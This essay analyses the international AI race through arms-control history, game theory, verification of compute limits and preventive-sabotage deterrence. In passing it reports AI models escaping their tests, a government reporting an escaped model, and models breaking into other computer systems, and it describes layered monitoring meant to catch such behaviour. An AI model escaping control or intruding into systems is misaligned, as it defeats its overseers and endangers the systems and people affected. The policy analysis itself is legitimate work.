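Even a lead that isn't decisive can be useful, because in most of the models of racing, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. Aschenbrenner's case for a "healthy lead" is much the same as Drexler's for a comfortable one. But *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that calls for such a lead, also says that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Chinese readers will notice that claim, though American readers may find the case for a healthy lead reassuring.

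*Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks Americans to imagine the positions reversed, with China's released models about six months ahead, its laboratories becoming more secretive, and the few American informants left inside unable to say how large the real lead is. The essay concludes that pushing to win would be a major blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to be safe and in the right hands. The thought experiment describes well how a lead looks to the country that is behind, but it is less convincing as a reason for the United States to give up its own lead, since Americans would then have the same fear of China.

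Drexler saw this problem. He warned that the Soviets would find out about any all-out secret programme and might attack while they still could. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead but make it less threatening. He thought they should run the work through institutions that were as open as possible and whose aims would be hard to change, offer the Soviets a part in it, and avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the leading force would stop everyone else from catching up. No rival would feel safe with a leader that intended to do that, however open its institutions were.

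A rival has more reason to look at what the leader is building than at the length of its lead, since the leader could use a year to test a system carefully or to prepare an attack. If the rival's own nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, it can tolerate being behind for a while. It has much more to fear from a leader that is learning to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, even if the lead is short.

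A cautious leader could therefore offer to leave its rival's nuclear deterrent alone without losing any of the time it needs for safety work. But the rival would have to believe the offer, and the early Cold War gives little reason to expect that it would. In 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs, too few to defeat the Soviet Union, but Stalin was already running a crash programme to get his own.

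## Can agreement or restraint prevent the race?

A rival that doubts a leader's promises might still trust an agreement it can check. It might also feel safer if the leader gave up the technology entirely. Writers on nanotechnology debated both ideas, and most of their objections also apply to AI.

### Giving the technology up

In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, Bill Joy argued for relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge as well as the building of certain machines. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he called a "shining example" (Vandermolen 2006, *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*). When Nixon ended the programme in 1969, he had its stocks destroyed without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Joy's explanation was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country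 that develops them mostly creates new threats to itself. That reasoning fits assemblers well, since anyone who stole a working design could use it.

In other ways, biological weapons were much easier to give up. They had almost no civilian use, and American generals doubted their value in battle. The United States also had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it could stop even if other countries didn't. This deterrent mattered because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing the treaty that followed. On Drexler's assumptions, a country that gave up assemblers while a rival carried on would have no comparable protection.

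In *Engines of Creation*, published fourteen years before Joy's essay, Drexler explained why he thought bans would fail. If one country bans the research, it hands the lead to the others. A worldwide ban would avoid that, but he saw no natural place to draw the line and no workable way to check that everyone had stopped. Chemists, biologists and computer scientists all do work that could lead to assemblers, and most of it is useful for something else. Banning the research at an early stage would deprive the world of new medicines, while banning only the later stages would leave every signatory close to building an assembler, so whoever broke the treaty first would gain the most.

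The lack of a natural line is the weaker of these two objections. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a number with no special meaning in physics. The trouble came from measuring the explosions, as American officials accused the Soviets for years of exceeding the limit while many seismologists thought the officials were misreading the signals. An arbitrary line can work if both sides can tell when someone has crossed it, so Drexler's case against a worldwide ban rests mainly on verification.

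### Regulate, do nothing or forbid

In 2006, Thomas Vandermolen, an American naval officer, compared three policies for molecular manufacturing. His article is one of the few from inside the armed forces to treat the race as a problem of policy rather than engineering.

The first option was to do nothing and let governments and companies regulate themselves. Vandermolen called this a strategy of hope. Several programmes would probably succeed at about the same time and start an arms race, and whoever was ahead would be unlikely to accept rules that reduced its lead.

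The second was to ban research. He thought this almost as dangerous, though the danger would take longer to appear. Like Treder, he expected molecular manufacturing to be harder to detect than a nuclear programme, since it needs no unusual materials. Nearly everyone would want a technology that could make clean water, cheap houses and electricity, whereas only some governments want biological weapons. Poor countries would have the most to gain from breaking the ban. Countries that obeyed the ban would have no defence against one that didn't, unless they kept secret programmes of their own, which would also break it.

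Vandermolen preferred international regulation based on a proposal from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. An international organisation would run a closely guarded crash programme to develop a nanofactory, a sealed machine with built-in limits on what it could make. It would then give nanofactories away, starting with the poorest countries, so that governments had less reason to develop their own. It could also withhold them from governments that refused to cooperate. He opposed an American monopoly because a purely American project might lose to one that drew on scientists everywhere, and because the world would resent a single superpower having the technology.

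He acknowledged that hackers everywhere would try to break into the machines, so each would have to destroy itself if someone tampered with it. He also expected that some groups would still hide their own projects. Keeping secrets inside an international organisation would be "horrendously difficult", and setting one up would take years of diplomacy.

A larger problem, which Vandermolen mentioned only as a requirement, is that the approved nanofactory has to come before any competitor's, so the regulator must win the race it is meant to prevent. States outside the organisation would see a well-funded secret programme hurrying to finish first, and they might not care much that it was international. The plan would work better if every state able to build assemblers joined at the start, but then it would depend on the agreement that Vandermolen expected to take years.

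### Limiting weapons instead of research

Other writers hoped to avoid these problems by restricting what states could build with nanotechnology. In 2002 Sean Howard, an editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, proposed an "inner space" treaty modelled on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The older treaty bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit and reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes. Howard wanted similar protection for atoms and molecules before anyone had made weapons at that scale.

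The comparison works well on timing, because the superpowers agreed to the 1967 treaty partly because neither had yet based its security on bombs in orbit. A ban is usually easier to accept before soldiers depend on the weapon. The comparison is weaker on verification, since anyone with radar can see a rocket going into orbit, but checking "inner space" would mean looking inside every laboratory and factory.

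Altmann offered a method for deciding what to ban, which he called preventive arms control. Analysts first work out what a technology could do, then how armed forces would use it. They judge the result by three groups of criteria:

- **Law and existing treaties.** Would the technology undermine arms control agreements or the laws of war, or help someone make weapons of mass destruction?
- **Stability.** Would it make a surprise attack more tempting, start an arms race or spread easily to other states?
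- **People and society.** Would it endanger health, the environment, political freedom or the systems that society depends on?

If a technology does badly, the analysts design a limit and a way to verify compliance. Altmann recommended bans on most mobile robots smaller than roughly 20 to 50 centimetres and on small arms that contain no metal, as well as a ten-year moratorium on non-medical implants and other manipulation of soldiers' bodies. Inspectors can check the two bans with a ruler or a metal detector, without judging anybody's intentions. All these limits would be useful even if nobody ever built an assembler. But a state could obey all of them and still be first to develop one, so they would limit some results of the race more than the race itself.

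Gubrud's proposal addressed the danger he feared most, a sudden build-up. He wanted states to ban large-scale production of weapons and let one another watch for it. Such a ban is much easier to check than a ban on research, because a laboratory can fit in one building, while producing a million tonnes of machines takes raw materials, land and an enormous amount of energy, and the waste heat would be visible from orbit.

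But the inspectors would have to be present almost constantly. Even if factories took twelve hours to double, a cheating state could quadruple its factories between daily checks, and at the doubling speed Gubrud assumes, even hourly checks would be too slow. The ban would also leave states free to perfect their designs, so each could be ready to break out at any moment. The ban could still give states more time in a crisis, if someone was ready to act on an alarm within hours.

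### How much checking is enough?

Inspection can be useful without being perfect. With the payoffs used earlier, a state in the stag hunt needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will show restraint before it does the same, while a state in the prisoner's dilemma races whatever it expects its rival to do.

Suppose inspectors watch both states and catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other state to start racing too. If the cheat is caught, both states get 2, as if they had raced from the beginning. The trust a state needs before restraint is worthwhile falls to (2 − 2d)/(3 − d) in the stag hunt and 2 − 2d in the prisoner's dilemma.

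| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed in the stag hunt | Trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 67% | Restraint never pays |
| 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 80% | 18% | 40% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% |

If inspectors catch more than half of all violations in time, a state that expects its rival to comply no longer gains by cheating, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The timing requirement is demanding, because detecting a violation is of little use if the cheating state can win a decisive lead before its rival catches up.

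The table also leaves out a danger of inspection that the political scientists Coe and Vaynman described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). To be sure that B is not cheating, A needs to see inside B's bases, factories and laboratories, and the same access can show A where B's weapons are, how well they work and how to destroy them. They can agree only if B can safely allow as much access as A needs, so two honest governments that both want a limit may still fail to agree on one.

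In the payoff tables, exposure to attack lowers the value of shared restraint. If that value falls below 2, a state prefers racing to the agreement, no matter how trustworthy its rival is.

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War, which together account for nearly 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq shows that the fear of inspections can be reasonable. United Nations inspectors spent years there looking for forbidden weapons. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country, and American newspapers soon reported that the United States had used the inspectors' eavesdropping equipment to follow Saddam Hussein's security forces.

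The same problem is part of why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years writing rules for visits to laboratories. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would put military and commercial secrets at risk and still would not catch a determined cheat. If that was right, no level of access would have been satisfactory, because even visits intrusive enough to expose secrets could not have reliably shown that a country was complying.

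Limits on large missiles were easier. In 1972 the superpowers froze the number of missile launchers each had, which the other could count by satellite without entering its territory. Each already knew roughly where the other's silos were, so the agreement revealed little new.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to stop a nuclear arms race by agreement failed in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, reported that March on how the world might control atomic energy. Its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, since the same plants can serve peaceful and military purposes. They proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any country that built such a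 plant itself would be in violation, whatever the plant's stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose as his delegate, presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then discuss how to check compliance. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

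Each proposal asked one side to take the larger risk first. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs on the word of a closed police state. Baruch's would have required the Soviets to let foreigners search their country for uranium and nuclear plants while the United States alone had the bomb. American air force planners then knew so little about Soviet industry that they relied on captured German photographs to choose targets. Inspections for hidden reactors would have greatly improved the planners' maps.

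The plan might have failed even without this problem. Stalin had begun his crash programme the previous August, and perhaps no agreement would have persuaded him to give it up. Baruch's attack on the veto would have been hard for the Soviets to accept on any issue. The failure is therefore consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory but does not prove it. It also shows that the order of concessions can ruin an agreement even if both sides accept the intended outcome.

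### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. The previous official talks had been in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The first new session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

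The White House calls the US-China talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the talks are about machines far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). But the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November".

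It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. But Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin five days later, still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month, and the main reports of the summit don't mention a separate session between officials. If the leaders' conversation counts, they met the deadline, though they can't have had much time for the details because they also discussed trade, energy, Iran and Taiwan.

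Bessent said after the summit that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it. Keeping the pledge would make an accidental war less likely, but it would not slow the development of AI.

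The incident channel is more practical but also unfinished. The governments have not made clear what would count as an incident or what they would tell each other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Some Chinese participants seem to want firm answers. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the November talks should define a major risk and called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that doesn't report them.

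A government that used the channel would reveal some of what Coe and Vaynman expect states to hide. By reporting an escaped model, it would admit that its controls had failed and give its rival an idea of what the model can do. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and blamed infected meat. The channel is therefore most likely to work for incidents that the other side would soon notice anyway, such as a model breaking into foreign computers. It would still be useful in those cases, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack.

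Abiri wants the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since reporting helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent partly addressed this in his speech by saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. No one would have to follow those practices, but shared tests might later help the two governments agree on what to limit.

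Trump's public statements mostly oppose limits on AI. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Days later he turned down calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, however, says Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong, 2026).

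These statements are compatible if Trump accepts warnings and conversation but rejects shared rules. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same distinction when he said, as quoted by Stan, that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but his position is hard to test because he has not publicly offered to slow Chinese development or let foreign inspectors in. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

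### American rules for American companies

A country can also restrain its own companies without waiting for a rival. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

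Auditing the auditors makes sense after several companies' models escaped their tests over the summer. But the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, though the text allows that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Gan's model suggests that safety work without a limit on speed leaves most of the danger from racing in place. The reports also go to the companies' own directors, so Beijing can't learn from them whether American laboratories are holding back.

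The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

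Both of Drexler's objections apply. The bill's list of precursor traits is meant to set a limit on a path that has no natural stopping place, and Reason complains that systems people already use are past that limit. If the bill passed and China did nothing similar, Chinese companies about half a year behind could take the lead.

But the second objection treats China's behaviour as fixed. In a stag hunt, an American ban would make Chinese leaders more confident of American restraint. The ban would be unusually believable because American laws are public, journalists and courts would expose many violations, and a company with thousands of employees could hardly train a giant model in secret. It would still be risky, since nobody knows how Chinese leaders would respond. Congress could reduce the risk by writing a ban that lapses after a year or two unless China adopts one too. A pause that long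 would outlast an American lead of six months, so the United States might have to catch up afterwards. How bad that would be depends on whether a short lead can be decisive.

### Could anyone check a limit on computing?

Training the largest AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. This would have made Vandermolen more hopeful about a ban. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed, and would draw about 40 megawatts. Most proposals for verification therefore start with counting chips.

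One of the strictest proposed agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

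Sixteen chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cheat would need a much larger cluster, and having one outside a monitored facility would already break the agreement, whatever it was running. This applies Oppenheimer's 1946 idea to data centres, so inspectors don't have to work out what an unregistered cluster is for.

Someone would still have to check what happens inside monitored data centres. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested having each chip occasionally save a record of the model it is working on, while the developer keeps a log of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then rerun a few short stretches of the logged training. If the results matched the chips' records, the developer had probably done what it said. If a large part of a chip's working time had no matching log,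 the chip might have been training something else.

Coe and Vaynman's problem takes an unusual form in AI. Both governments can already see each other's large data centres from orbit, so inspections would reveal few new targets. The secrets at risk are inside the data centres. A spy could copy the file containing a finished model, and a glimpse of the training method might save a rival months. Shavit proposed repeating the calculation on computers that both sides trust, which would report only whether the records matched. It remains difficult to build a computer that each side's intelligence service believes the other has not tampered with.

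In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent methods of verification, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. If the methods fail independently, the chances of escaping each one multiply. Even if each had only a 40 percent chance of catching a cheat, the cheat would escape all six about 5 percent of the time. By the table above, that would be enough for an agreement between states that hardly trust each other, provided that the cheating was detected in time. But a government that controls its own factories, police and press could probably defeat several methods at once. Baker and colleagues also warned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

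The most obvious weakness is that the first count could miss some chips. A country that had a million H100s and hid 3 percent of them would have enough for the 100-day run described above. Forty megawatts is a lot of electricity for an office building, but an aluminium smelter can use ten times as much. Inspectors would need good records of how many chips the factories had made and where each one went, and those records get harder to reconstruct each year without an agreement.

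Better training methods would also lower the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model, so the limit would have to keep falling. The Institute's proposal therefore also restricts research on such methods. Drexler thought nobody could check a ban on research, and checking one is no easier in AI, where a useful idea can fit on a page.

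## Can a rival be stopped by denial or force?

A state that can't get an agreement with its rival, or doesn't trust the one it has, may try to stop the rival instead. It can withhold something the rival needs, such as computer chips, or destroy what the rival has built. It can do either without the rival's consent, but doing so gives the rival a new reason to be afraid.

### Why a declining state may prefer war now

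In the security dilemma, states arm because they are unsure what the others want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, described how a commitment problem can lead to war even when each side understands the other perfectly. Suppose state B is growing stronger than state A. B can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. A may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

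A may fear a stronger rival even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon argued that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914 German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could have broken up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thought such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thought this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but didn't cause the war by itself.

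In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 40 percent chance once B has finished a new weapon. War destroys 20 percent of the prize, and the winner takes the rest.

If A fights now, it gets 0.7 × 80, or 56, on average. If it waits, B could get 0.6 × 80, or 48, by fighting later, so A will have to offer B 48 and keep 52. A therefore fights now. Both states would do better with a permanent split of, say, 65 to 35, since B can expect only 24 from a war today. But A knows that B would demand 48 as soon as it was strong enough.

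For states that care about the long run, Powell's condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the fall in A's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. Here the left side is 0.24 and the right side 0.2. If war destroyed 25 percent of the prize, A would wait. Even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would not justify a war that destroyed half the prize or more, which is reassuring about nuclear powers.

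The formula is less reassuring about a decisive lead, because it assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today, which limits what B can demand. If a new weapon let B win with almost no damage, B could demand everything, and A would have a reason to fight now, even if the war were terribly destructive. A government that says the winner of the AI race will dominate the world gives its rivals this reason to fight, whether or not the claim is true.

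Powell also showed that the advantage of striking first, which Gubrud feared in a nanotechnology standoff, can cause war in the same way. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power to the opponent.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops it. Rendall and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that very capable AI might help states make binding commitments. That would remove the cause of the risk, but states would need this help before they had built AI able to provide it.

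### When nobody is sure there is a programme

In the example, A knows that B is building a weapon. Real governments often don't know whether a rival is building one. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, found that if A can see everything B invests in, peace prevails, because B knows that starting a programme would bring an attack. If B can hide its programme, it may hope to finish the weapon before A notices. A knows this, so it may attack without firm evidence.

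The same numbers show how much evidence of a programme A needs before attacking is worthwhile. If B has no programme, A's chance of winning stays at 70 percent, so A has to offer B only 24 and keeps 76. If q is the probability that B does have a programme, waiting is worth 76 − 24q on average. Fighting is still worth 56, so A attacks only if q is above 83 percent. This threshold changes sharply with the cost of war.

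| Share of the prize that war destroys | A attacks | A waits, B has no programme | A waits, B has a programme | A attacks if a programme is more likely than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 63 | 73 | 46 | 37% |
| 20% | 56 | 76 | 52 | 83% |
| 25% | 52.5 | 77.5 | 55 | Never |

When A has little to lose from war, it attacks on much weaker evidence. If it attacked whenever it saw a 40 percent chance that its rival had a programme, and its estimates were accurate, six out of ten attacks would hit a state without one. Debs and Monteiro similarly concluded that more effective preventive wars are more likely to fall on states that aren't arming. They illustrated this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

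### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the raid had mixed effects, although people had for years cited it as proof that a few bombs could stop a nuclear programme. The attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but it also forced the country to take a slower and harder technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

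Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted to gain experience from Osirak in case it later acquired a more suitable reactor that nobody inspected, and had not meant to make plutonium for weapons in Osirak itself. The reactor could therefore have helped Iraq towards a bomb, but less directly than Israel believed. Nobody can know whether Saddam Hussein would have started a weapons programme without the attack, especially as he was already at war with Iran. The Iraqi programme was ended by the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed, which uncovered large enrichment sites whose purpose the attacking countries had not known.

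Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the programmes, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because they often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important targets were. The sample is small, and attacks on well-hidden programmes would probably achieve less on average, because governments choose targets they think they can destroy.

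The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann called this a paradox, because early attacks are also the hardest to justify in international law. Early attacks also rest on the weakest evidence. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the programmes attacked were peaceful and under international inspection. Another example is the wartime sabotage of a Norwegian heavy water plant, which was meant to stop a German bomb. Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb effort in 1942, before the successful raid.

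Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country with little more than a reactor may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. Syria never rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, although the civil war that began four years later would have made that difficult anyway. A country that already knows how to enrich uranium can rebuild faster, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a bomb. In 2011 she said that an attack on Iran might lead it to get a weapon sooner.

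### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that nuclear sites came under attack again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026.

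The plants were easier to destroy than the uranium. Just before the first attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) says the agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is. If Iran still has all of it and can enrich it further, that is enough for nine or ten bombs. Officials and experts cited by Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*, said the war may have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. The Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the delay was significant but that Iran has what it needs to rebuild.

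The attacks also left the rest of the world knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites, and in the agency's latest quarter they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

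By late 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb, so Braut-Hegghammer's worst fear had not come true. But she also warned that attacks can drive a programme underground and make it harder to judge, which describes Iran well. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the first campaign reduced what Iran could do but increased everyone's doubt about what it was doing. Such doubt invites more attacks. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes a September 2026 report that raised alarm about a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

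### Drexler's objection to force

In 1986 Drexler considered whether one power could stop nanotechnology everywhere by force. He thought that power would have to conquer nuclear-armed states that meant to stay independent. It would then have to watch the whole world forever, because the knowledge needed to build assemblers would still exist and somebody could start again.

Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its enrichment plants were large, needed rare equipment and had been under inspection for years. Even so, two campaigns by much stronger air forces left its most dangerous material unaccounted for. An attacker would have far less to look for if the target were a laboratory working on assemblers. Truman rejected preventive war when the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, and the United States later considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not. The case for attacking a rival that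 already has nuclear weapons is weaker still.

Drexler's objection applies to a state that doesn't yet have assemblers. He expected that a state that had them could police its enemies' territory. If he was right, force would become practical just when a rival had the most reason to attack first.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Threatening to attack a rival's project might work better than attacking it. That is the idea behind *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would refrain from making a bid for superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

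The threatened responses range from spying and covert interference to open attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that great powers are already roughly in this position, since AI projects are vulnerable and no major power would let another gain control over its survival. They want governments to make the arrangement safer by discussing what would provoke a response, and by building large data centres away from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

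In theory, this is the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro, in which the threat of a preventive attack deters a rival from pursuing the programme that would provoke one. The threat works only if a state can see what its rival is doing, can stop it when necessary, and can do so with losses low enough to make the threat believable.

Critics have challenged all three. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence happens inside computers, and nobody agrees on when an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but one that acts on signs such as a large data centre may attack a company that is only training a better chatbot.

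Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were among those who doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In the Cold War each side knew that enough of the other's missiles would survive a first strike to destroy it, but a country can't be as certain that sabotage will stop a rival's AI project. The best-known successful sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which analysts think ruined about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places, and its researchers remember what they have learned, so a saboteur would probably have to attack repeatedly.

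Covert sabotage may also fail to deter, because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault. Open sabotage avoids that problem but could start a war. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems, and so overestimate its chances of winning.

The most serious difficulty, which follows from the table above, is that states will attack on weaker evidence when attacking carries less risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors need sabotage to be low-risk, since nobody would believe a threat to risk nuclear war over a training run. If sabotage became routine, each side might attack projects that were never bids for superintelligence and hide its own projects better in response.

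Supporters can reasonably reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A government planning a secret crash programme has to consider that its rival might sabotage it, even if sabotage has only a fair chance of working. The threat of sabotage could also help an agreement on limits by making cheating less attractive. It is more convincing as a support for an agreement, where inspectors provide some of the evidence, than as a substitute for one.

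### Denying a rival the chips

Denial is less dangerous than sabotage because it destroys nothing on the rival's soil. It would do little to stop a rival from developing molecular manufacturing, which needs no special materials, but a rival in AI needs advanced chips. The United States has restricted the sale of these chips to China since October 2022.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits by renting chips in other countries. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

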